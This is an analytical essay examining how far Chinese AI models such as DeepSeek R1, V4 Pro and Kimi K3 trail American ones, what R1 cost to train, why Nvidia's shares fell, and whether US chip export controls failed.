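DeepSeek's technical report was much more favorable. On the tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement is due to the choice of tests. CAISI also found V4 Pro nearly level with GPT-5.5 in contest mathematics, at 97% against 100% on a mock AIME. The model fell well behind on tests whose questions developers cannot see. It scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, which requires translating programs between programming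 languages, and 46% against 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

Private questions are better evidence of general ability than published ones, since a developer can tune a model for the style of a published test even if none of the questions leak. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look weak. To check that it was running the model properly, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

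The 8-month estimate is still approximate. It weights every domain equally, which makes a few tests very influential. V4 Pro's results in abstract reasoning and cybersecurity each rested on a single benchmark. Those two benchmarks and PortBench carried about half the weight in V4 Pro's evaluation, and it did worst on those three. CAISI also estimated its cybersecurity score from only part of the test. Someone who cared more about science and mathematics could derive a shorter lag from the same results.

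The formula also treats ability as a single quantity, although Chinese models are better at some things than others. Outsiders cannot check the private tests, and the testers work for a government with a stake in the result. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates", a stronger claim than the mathematics and science scores support.

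The lag is probably real despite these objections. V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation, as well as on the government's own tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, gives a similar range from external data, with the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It compares open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones, but many of the leading open models were Chinese.

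### Kimi K3 and the rest of 2026

The gap narrowed in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, had similar overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lag was therefore about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both much newer than GPT-5.2. On PortBench, however, it scored 42%, about the same as V4 Pro and well below Opus 4.8's 61%.

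Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, came closer to the frontier than any Chinese model since R1. Taboga reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. This score was comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and behind only those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on realistic tasks from many occupations. Only Fable 5 did better than K3 on a test of long office projects that involved producing spreadsheets and presentations.

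Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had come out only in June, in front-end coding tests run by Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). A few days later, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) said the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

That conclusion rests on the kind of evidence that made R1 look level with o1. K3 also wrote about 130 million tokens in the Artificial Analysis tests, Taboga notes, compared with 63 million for the median model, so a tester who capped the length of its output would probably have ranked it lower. K3 did fall well short of the best American models in the narrower *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave no score for overall ability.

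Some trackers express the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of around 3%, the lowest on record.

Such percentages are easy to misread because scores bunch together near the top of a test. V4 Pro scored only six points lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond (90% versus 96%), but it got two and a half times as many questions wrong. Converting a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast the leading models are improving.

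Late-2026 estimates of the lag in months are less dramatic than the July headlines. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China 3 to 12 months behind in a report that appears in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). At the end of November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That figure is an upper limit on what may happen, so it doesn't show that the typical lag has returned to nine months, but it does suggest that K3 had not ended the American lead.

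### Which estimates R1 contradicted

R1 counts most clearly against the belief that China was years behind. Chow recalls that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) mentions earlier estimates of up to five. Anyone who still held such a view at the end of 2024 should have given it up. Amodei's point that reasoning models were briefly easy to make does not change this, because the method worked only on a strong base model, which a country three years behind would not have had.

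The evidence also counts against the view that Chinese models would stay a year or more behind. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner roughly estimated the gap at more than a year, and Clark puts the US lead before R1 at 18 months. R1 alone might have been a lucky result from a country that was generally a year behind, but V3 was already closer than that, and CAISI's estimates of 8 months for V4 Pro and 6 months for GLM-5.2 are hard to reconcile with a lasting one-year gap.

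When R1 came out, Chinese models were about half a year behind American ones across a broad range of work, by Clark's estimate, and most measurements since have fallen between four and nine months. R1's best-known scores made that lag easy to miss. The lag in mathematics was six weeks, but R1 did not show that the overall American lead had shrunk that much. Chinese models stayed close to the frontier in mathematics for the next year and a half, and several companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, continued to produce good reasoning models, contrary to Amodei's forecast.

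An eight-month lead is small compared with the two years Aschenbrenner wanted in 2024. His six-month safety pause would leave American developers only two months ahead, and he expected developers that close to a rival to keep going.

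## What R1 cost to train and why Nvidia's shares fell

R1's reported cost caused more alarm in January 2025 than its test scores did. On 27 January, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) repeated the version most readers heard, that DeepSeek had developed its new model in two months for under $6 million, or 3 to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on o1. The $6 million figure was real, but it covered V3, R1's base model. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed what it spent turning V3 into R1.

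Commentators that week ran together four different quantities.

| Quantity | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.576 million | Notional rent for the chips during one successful run |
| The training that turned V3 into R1 | $294,000 | The same, for the later stages |
| DeepSeek's spending as a company | About $1.6 billion on servers (an outside estimate) | Equipment for research, failed runs, serving users and the hedge fund's trading |
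| R1's price to users | $2.19 per million output tokens | What DeepSeek chose to charge |

### The two training bills

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 to post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total came to $5.576 million, which the report says excludes earlier research and trial runs. Many readers missed that caveat. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first objected that the numbers people were citing "are not yet true", then added a note that DeepSeek had said as much.

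Others suspected DeepSeek of understating even the final run. The research group Epoch AI checked the arithmetic in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The hours DeepSeek reported imply that its chips ran at about 23% of their maximum speed, a mediocre rate. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently because the chips must constantly exchange data. If DeepSeek had hidden a large part of its chip time, the reported hours would probably imply an implausibly high efficiency. Amodei cautions in his essay that outsiders can check the size of the model but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

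DeepSeek published the cost of training R1 itself in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. It reported 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the later training of R1 took 41,000, and producing the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* set the $294,000 against Altman's 2023 remark that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That compares the final stage of training one model with the full training of another. The comparable figure for R1, including its base model, is about $5.9 million.

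The figure for R1 also comes from DeepSeek itself, but it is plausible. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million in January, before the disclosure, using details in the first version of the paper. That estimate assumed that the model wrote 64 answers to each question in reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek used 16. The chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had suggested in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek left R1's computing out of the paper because readers could work out from it how many chips the company owned. A run on 512 chips reveals very little about that total, so the later disclosure neither confirms nor refutes their suspicion.

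### What the company spent

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and that running them cost another $944 million. They were "confident" that more than $500 million had gone on the AI chips alone. Amodei estimated the cost of the chips at about $1 billion, based on press reports of how many DeepSeek had. Both estimates depend on the number of chips, which was never certain.

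Patel and colleagues compare the $6 million to one line in a product's bill of materials. V3's memory compression alone took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and reportedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. If a final training run were the main expense in AI, they point out, Anthropic would not need to raise billions of dollars. Later evidence from other companies supports their argument. Epoch AI analyzed the spending that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before listing their shares in 2026. It found that final runs used less than half of the research computing at both companies, as at a third company it had studied.

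But $1.6 billion overstates the cost of V3, because servers last for years and DeepSeek shared its machines with High-Flyer, which used them for trading. It is more useful to estimate what a newcomer would need to repeat the run. At the roughly $20,000 a chip that Amodei's estimate implies, buying 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million before networking, buildings and electricity. The newcomer would also need to know what DeepSeek learned from its failed experiments, although the company published much of that.

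### What users paid

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same ratio and describes R1 as matching o1 "at a fraction of the cost". The ratio compares prices, which could differ this much even if the two models cost the same to run.

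Epoch AI thought the price gap came mostly from profit margins, with OpenAI taking a large profit on each token and DeepSeek very little. Patel and colleagues also believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. Some of the gap probably came from efficiency. V3 activates few parameters for each token, and its memory compression cuts the stored data by about 93% compared with the standard method, according to Patel and colleagues. Outsiders could not see OpenAI's costs, so they could not tell how much of the 27-fold gap came from each source.

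Comparing R1 with o1-preview also makes the price gap look unusually wide. According to the prices Taboga collected, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens, less than five times R1's price. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released a month before R1, caused no panic, although Patel and colleagues report that it was cheaper than R1 and did better on the few benchmarks Google published. R1's open weights did make one lasting difference to prices, because any company with suitable chips could offer the same model and undercut DeepSeek.

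### Eleven times fewer chip hours than Llama

V3's training was most often compared with that of Llama 3.1-405B, an open model Meta released in July 2024. According to Meta's figures, as given in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, the 405-billion-parameter version took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times V3's total, yet V3 performed at least as well. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, treat the ratio as a rough measure of DeepSeek's gain in efficiency, but warn that the chips and several of the methods differed.

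Most of the ratio arises because Llama, a "dense" model, uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion. That difference alone is a factor of 11, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling helped it keep most of this advantage.

The gap can look much larger in dollars because the estimates price chip time differently. Taboga cites a Stanford estimate of $170 million for Llama, 30 times V3's $5.576 million. The Llama figure works out at about $5.50 per chip hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million, so the difference in hourly price accounts for nearly two-thirds of the Stanford estimate.

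Llama was a strong model for its date, scoring 128 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and two points below the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Meta had chosen an expensive design, so Llama's cost was a poor guide to what the most efficient American laboratories were spending. The best evidence of their spending comes from Amodei, whose company made Sonnet.

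### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Developers constantly find ways to get the same ability from less computing, and he guessed that this cut the cost of a given level of ability by about 4 times a year. V3 was also weaker than the best American models of a year earlier. He put the difference at about 2 times "on the scaling curve", meaning that even with the old methods a developer could have matched V3 for half of what those models cost. Multiplying the two gives the saving to expect:

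4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper

Amodei would not say exactly what Sonnet had cost, only that it was "a few $10M's". Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his description.

Amodei's guess of 4 times a year is a little high but reasonable. His former team at OpenAI had estimated only 1.68 times a year in 2020, and he thought the pace had since increased. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares his guess with two other estimates, both about 3 times a year. A December 2025 forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the cost of reaching a level someone else has already reached may fall by a factor of perhaps 60 a year. If so, V3's low cost would be even less surprising. But reasoning models complicate such estimates, because they can make up for less training by using more computing power when they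 answer.

Amodei was less careful with the dates. By his own account, Anthropic had trained Sonnet 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3, so he should not have counted a full year's improvement. If costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. If they fall by a factor of 3 each year, the range is 1.9 to 2.5. If V3 was 2 times weaker, the trend predicts a model about 4 to 6 times cheaper than Sonnet, rather than 8.

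The factor of 2 for V3's weaker performance is the hardest part of Amodei's argument to defend. He called it "quite generous" to V3 and referred to tests inside and outside Anthropic, but he published no calculation. In DeepSeek's own report, V3 scores roughly level with Sonnet and GPT-4o, ahead of both in mathematics and slightly behind Sonnet in software engineering. In the example Amodei uses to explain scaling, spending ten times as much on training adds 20 percentage points to a coding score. On that curve, a factor of 2 adds only 6 points, so a different choice of tests could easily remove or double the difference.

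The next table shows how much depends on the two things he kept private. The sums for Sonnet are guesses that fit his phrase.

| If Sonnet cost | V3 was cheaper by | If V3 was 2 times weaker (trend: 4 to 6 times cheaper) | If V3 was as good (trend: 2 to 3 times cheaper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 times | Slightly behind the trend | Slightly ahead |
| $30 million | 5.4 times | On the trend | Ahead |
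| $50 million | 9 times | Ahead | Far ahead |

Amodei's claim that V3 was "on-trend at best" holds in only two of the six cases, so he was more confident than his evidence allowed. His broader point, that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, still holds. Even in the case most favorable to DeepSeek, V3 was three to five times cheaper than the trend predicts. That would be excellent engineering, but it amounts to about a year's progress.

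He had obvious reasons to play V3 down. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, and Sonnet's output cost users about seven times as much as R1's. Anthropic also raises money on the understanding that the best models need enormous budgets. But his argument is partly inconvenient for him too. If a rival can reproduce any model several times more cheaply within a year, the company that made it has little time to earn back what it spent, and the Effective Altruism Forum essay saw worrying implications for Anthropic and OpenAI in his argument. Epoch AI, which sells no rival model, reached a similar view of V3 in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. It considered the result impressive but not highly unusual, because the computing needed for a fixed level of ability had been shrinking about threefold each year.

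The cost of V3 is therefore weak evidence that China had found a new and much cheaper way to make AI, and better evidence that a Chinese laboratory had nearly kept pace with American laboratories as their costs fell. Amodei called it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate an expected saving. The low cost does not support the 2024 warning that China would catch up by outbuilding the United States, since DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3's final run and Meta had used 16,384 for Llama.

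### What investors sold on 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Commentators soon cited the fall as a measure of how serious the Chinese challenge was.

But other shares fell too, in a pattern that suggests investors had a different worry, that demand for data centres would be lower than expected. McKenna reported that Broadcom, another chip designer, was down more than 19% during the day. Oracle, which was investing in a $500 billion American data-centre project, was down about 15%. Two American electricity companies fell further than Nvidia: Constellation Energy by 20% and Vistra by more than 25%. Neither makes AI models, but both had soared in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need enormous amounts of power.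 Meta, which competed directly with DeepSeek in open models but was also one of the largest buyers of chips, ended the day up 1.9%.

Investors were betting on lower demand for computing. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that if DeepSeek really had a better method, it could mean "less demand for chips" and less need for power plants and data centres. Whether that claim is true depends on how much computing AI requires, not on where DeepSeek is based or whether China is about to overtake the United States.

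The 2024 warnings gave investors a reason to buy Nvidia. Aschenbrenner expected trillion-dollar computing clusters, and the congressional commission wanted the government to fund a race to AGI. An investor who saw R1 as the start of that race should have expected Washington and American companies to order more chips. Fear of China could have hurt Nvidia by making Washington more likely to ban its remaining sales there, but this would not explain why shares in American electricity companies fell. Alphabet's 4.2% fall is easier to explain by fear of foreign competition. Overall, though, the falls were much more likely if investors expected less spending on computing than if they expected a Chinese victory, so the falls do little to vindicate the threat claims.

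The delay was odd under either explanation, since DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure with V3 in December. Amodei thought people should have taken notice then. Nvidia's shares fell as far as they did partly because investors learned about DeepSeek suddenly, once newspapers put the cost in their headlines.

Nvidia's shares could fall 17% even if most investors didn't expect demand to collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors came to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half what they had thought, and a two-in-three chance that its value hadn't changed. The price should then fall by a third of 50%, or about 17%. Amodei called the fall "baffling". In hindsight investors forecast badly, but their forecast wasn't necessarily foolish, given that they had just heard about V3's training cost and had a weekend to think about it.

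### A second Chinese model, at a higher price

Like R1, Kimi K3 was an open-weight model close to the frontier, but it wasn't especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also wrote long answers, and running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for Sol and $712 for GLM-5.2.

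Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared how share prices moved around the two releases.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
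| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu) | no data | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and after K3, but Nvidia fell much less after K3. The heaviest losses in July 2026 were at two Chinese laboratories that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until K3 appeared. Taboga concludes that investors learned from R1 about how much computing AI needs, whereas they learned from K3 that there was one more strong supplier at existing prices.

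Nvidia's shares had no similar fall after the release of K3, another capable Chinese model, which supports the view that R1's reported low cost caused most of the earlier drop. But two events are too few to settle the matter, and Taboga warns that other news makes both hard to interpret. Companies were reporting earnings each time, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. He does not try to separate either model's effect from the rest, and says the declines cannot generally serve even as upper limits on those effects.

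The comparison has further weaknesses. Taboga has no January 2025 share prices for MiniMax and Z.ai, so R1 may have hurt China's smaller laboratories just as badly without his table showing it. By July 2026, investors had also watched Nvidia's sales grow for a year and a half after R1 and had grown used to good Chinese models, so they might have stayed calmer even if K3 had been as cheap as R1. Their experience could explain part of the difference between 17% and 4.6%.

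### Demand for chips after R1

The predicted fall in demand didn't happen. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Nvidia then announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company expected about $130 billion in the following quarter.

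People often explain this by the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Total spending is price multiplied by quantity, so the result depends on how much use grows as the price falls. If each task needs a quarter of the computing it did before, total computing halves when people run twice as many tasks and doubles when they run eight times as many.

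The second outcome is not guaranteed. Epoch AI notes that efficiency gains in modern energy markets usually reduce total energy use, and that better fuel economy mostly saves drivers money. US spending on computers did grow from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000 as the cost of a calculation plunged. But that share declined after the dot-com crash, even though calculations kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one.

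Epoch AI expected AI to follow the earlier pattern for two reasons. First, better methods make very large training runs more attractive, because the same budget now buys a better model. DeepSeek's main innovations should still work in much larger models, so American companies could adopt them and keep spending. Amodei also predicted that companies would put every saving into smarter models. Second, as AI gets cheaper and more capable, businesses can use it for work they now pay people to do, which is a far larger market than chatbots. Epoch AI conceded that if AI had stopped improving at the level of R1, demand would eventually have levelled off, and further efficiency would have cut spending on chips.

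Reasoning models also need more computing for each question, because they write so much before they answer. On the day of the crash, Nvidia correctly told reporters that running such models takes large numbers of its chips, though it had a commercial interest in saying so.

Use of AI has grown since then. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models from many companies, weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, according to Taboga. The share going to the closed models of the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but their volume still grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter attracts customers who switch models easily, so its figures probably overstate the shift towards cheap and open models.

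These figures show that the forecast that efficient models would soon shrink the market for chips was wrong, but they don't prove that R1 enlarged it. American companies were already planning huge data centres before January 2025, and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, later added to demand. Without DeepSeek's methods, developers might have bought even more chips to do the same work. Showing that the savings increased demand would require an estimate of what spending would have been without them, which can't be obtained from Nvidia's accounts.

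Chips remained scarce for Chinese developers too. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

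## Whether R1 showed that chip export controls had failed

Supporters of the chip controls had expected at least three different things from them. The table names each expectation and gives a result that would count against it.

| Claim | What the controls should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stop China from building models near the frontier | A Chinese model near the frontier |
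| Slowing | Delay Chinese models and limit how widely Chinese companies can run them | Chinese companies advancing as fast, and serving as many users, as they would with free access to chips |
| Capping | Keep China from the millions of chips that far stronger systems will need | A Chinese company getting that many chips despite strict controls, or building such a system without them |

### Who expected what before R1

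President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the aim of slowing China three weeks before the first chip export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that in advanced chips it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". He did not specify a level of AI that China must not reach.

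Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the controls, went further in December 2023, saying that the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models". The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024) quotes her remark and describes an industry that no longer knew what the goal was. In a Reuters interview the same month, carried by Cyprus Mail (2023), she said that Nvidia should keep selling China most AI chips, but not the most powerful ones, which would let China train frontier models.

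Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official now at CSIS, reports in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that government sources told him they had expected the October 2022 rules to come close to a block. They thought the rules would leave Chinese buyers with Nvidia's V100, a much slower chip from 2017.

Raimondo had given up on blocking a month before R1's release. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*, and she thought that federal money for American chipmaking mattered more. According to Asia Times, she now called the controls mere "speed bumps". Three weeks later her department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes as the most comprehensive American attempt so far to regulate the whole world's access to computing power. The framework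 makes most sense as a form of capping, because it targeted the chips China might get through other countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

Amodei published his own view on 6 January 2025, two weeks before R1, in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed titled *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) called the controls "a valuable tool in slowing China's AI development". They came close to the capping claim when they wrote that they expected China to need "years if not decades" to catch up in the quality and quantity of its chips, which would give the United States a head start in the four years they thought mattered most. But they gave no number of chips and did not say what kind of AI the controls would keep out of China's reach,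 details Amodei added only after R1 came out.

The op-ed didn't rule out a strong Chinese model either. It warned that Chinese companies were using shell companies to set up data centres abroad, which let them train on the best chips and catch up.

### The case for failure

On 29 January 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the clearest short case against the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues in four steps:

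1. DeepSeek built excellent models with a fraction of the computing power that leading American models needed.
2. American controls had made advanced chips scarce for DeepSeek.
3. Scarcity pushed its engineers to find efficient methods, which American engineers with plenty of chips had less reason to look for.
4. China will inevitably learn to make leading chips of its own, and will then have both the computing power and the methods.

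On this view the controls may be speeding China up, and the United States would do better to invest at home and outrun it.

Brookings said the first step of the argument depended on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate. Those figures have held up, but the saving was closer to the industry's usual trend of falling costs than most people thought at the time.

The best evidence for the second step comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. When a Chinese journalist asked him in July 2024 whether he planned to raise money, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*. He was speaking to a domestic audience six months before R1, so he was probably not trying to influence the American debate that followed. ChinaTalk reported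 that dozens of Chinese researchers and investors who met privately on 26 January 2025 similarly concluded that "no company has enough" computing power.

Both sides have used complaints like Liang's. Brookings argued that scarcity drove DeepSeek to be inventive, while Amodei and Pottinger cited an unnamed Chinese chief executive, almost certainly Liang, as evidence that the controls were working. But such complaints establish only that he wanted more chips, not how much better his models would have been with them or how much sooner they would have been ready.

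The third step is partly right. Many of V3's techniques suit chips with slow links, such as the H800. Allen cites this observation, from the analyst Ben Thompson, as strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. A team with H100s would have had less reason to develop those techniques. But Liang said V3's memory compression began with one young researcher's personal interest in redesigning part of the standard model.

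Another remark in Liang's interview is awkward for Brookings. He estimated that the best Chinese companies needed twice the computing of the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data:

2 × 2 = 4 times the computing for the same result

By then the controls had been in force for 21 months. If scarcity reliably produced efficiency, Chinese companies should already have been ahead. DeepSeek closed much of the gap with V3 five months later, so scarcity may have taken a while to have that effect. A talented team might also have done this without the scarcity.

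RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by two researchers at the policy institute, rejects the third step. They argue that every laboratory tries to get more out of a fixed budget, and that if having less computing power produced better ideas, the poorest start-ups would lead the field. This is a little unfair to Brookings, whose argument requires only that scarcity turns engineers' attention towards efficiency. Their stronger objection is that building a model takes many trial runs, most of which fail, so a company with fewer chips tests fewer ideas. The controls could therefore have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency and still have slowed it overall. R1 can't settle this, because it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

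Brookings gave no date for the fourth step, but the dispute depends on when it happens. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He called that "almost irrelevant", because he expected AI to settle the balance of power between 2026 and 2030.

Brookings also listed two older weaknesses in the controls, black-market chips and computing power rented abroad. Amodei worried less about renting because the chips' owner can cut off a customer at once, whereas a company with its own chips can train one model after another. However, a customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained.

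### DeepSeek's chips

The most widely used estimate of DeepSeek's chips comes from Patel and colleagues, the analysts who also estimated its spending. DeepSeek has not confirmed the chip estimate. The table follows Allen's summary.

| Chip | Reported number | Could a Chinese company buy it legally? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of R1 |
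| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

The last three belong to Nvidia's "Hopper" generation and account for the figure of 50,000 chips that people quoted in January 2025. Amodei had called them 50,000 H100s in some interviews, which he corrected in his essay. On these numbers, DeepSeek could have bought four-fifths of its Hopper chips legally.

If DeepSeek had any H100s, smugglers or a shell company must have obtained them, because even the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could not legally buy them. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls, but Allen points out that a company with H100s would have good reason to keep quiet about them. He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that it was well under way by early 2024. When smugglers heard that inspectors were coming, some copied the serial numbers of servers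 they had already sent to China onto other machines.

None of this affects the published account of V3, whose final training run used 2,048 H800s, about a fifth of the reported stock. Smuggled H100s may have helped with experiments.

Amodei thought that 50,000 chips put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major American companies, so its success was no surprise and it had not been "substantially more resource-constrained" than they were. That sits badly with his op-ed of three weeks earlier, in which a Chinese executive's shortage of chips was a sign of the controls' success. The comparison also treats all Hopper chips as equal. RAND puts the H20's computing power at 6.7 times below the H100's. Converting DeepSeek's Hopper chips into H100s gives:

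10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 ÷ 6.7) ≈ 24,500

If the American companies' chips were all at least as fast as H100s, those companies had four to six times DeepSeek's raw computing power, rather than two to three times. H20s are good at running models, so this ratio overstates DeepSeek's disadvantage in serving users. For training, though, Liang's complaint looks more accurate than Amodei's reassurance.

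### Amodei's reply

Amodei was wrong to answer the case for failure mainly by saying that nobody had designed the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips from China. Raimondo had said that the aim was to stop frontier models, and the officials Allen spoke to had expected China to be stuck with V100s. Those officials knew by December 2022 that sales of the H800 and A800 were defeating the policy. The Commerce Department banned both chips in October 2023 because they could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the meantime Nvidia had sold China more than $9 billion of products. That total covers more than AI chips, but Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's entire Hopper stock cost about $1 billion.

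He also read the mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were "working and adapting", since without them DeepSeek would have owned only H100s. The controls did leave DeepSeek with worse chips, which supports the claim that they slowed it, but those chips were still good enough to build R1.

Amodei's case for capping China's chip supply is about future AI. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips, and if China had them too, the world would be "bipolar". China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Without the chips, China would be behind in a "unipolar" world, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, the United States and its allies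 might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei thought only well-enforced controls could keep the chips from China.

Amodei thought a million chips would be harder to smuggle than 50,000. If 50,000 chips cost $1 billion, a million would cost about $20 billion, and he thought traders could hide $1 billion but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. He also thought a million chips would be hard to move physically.

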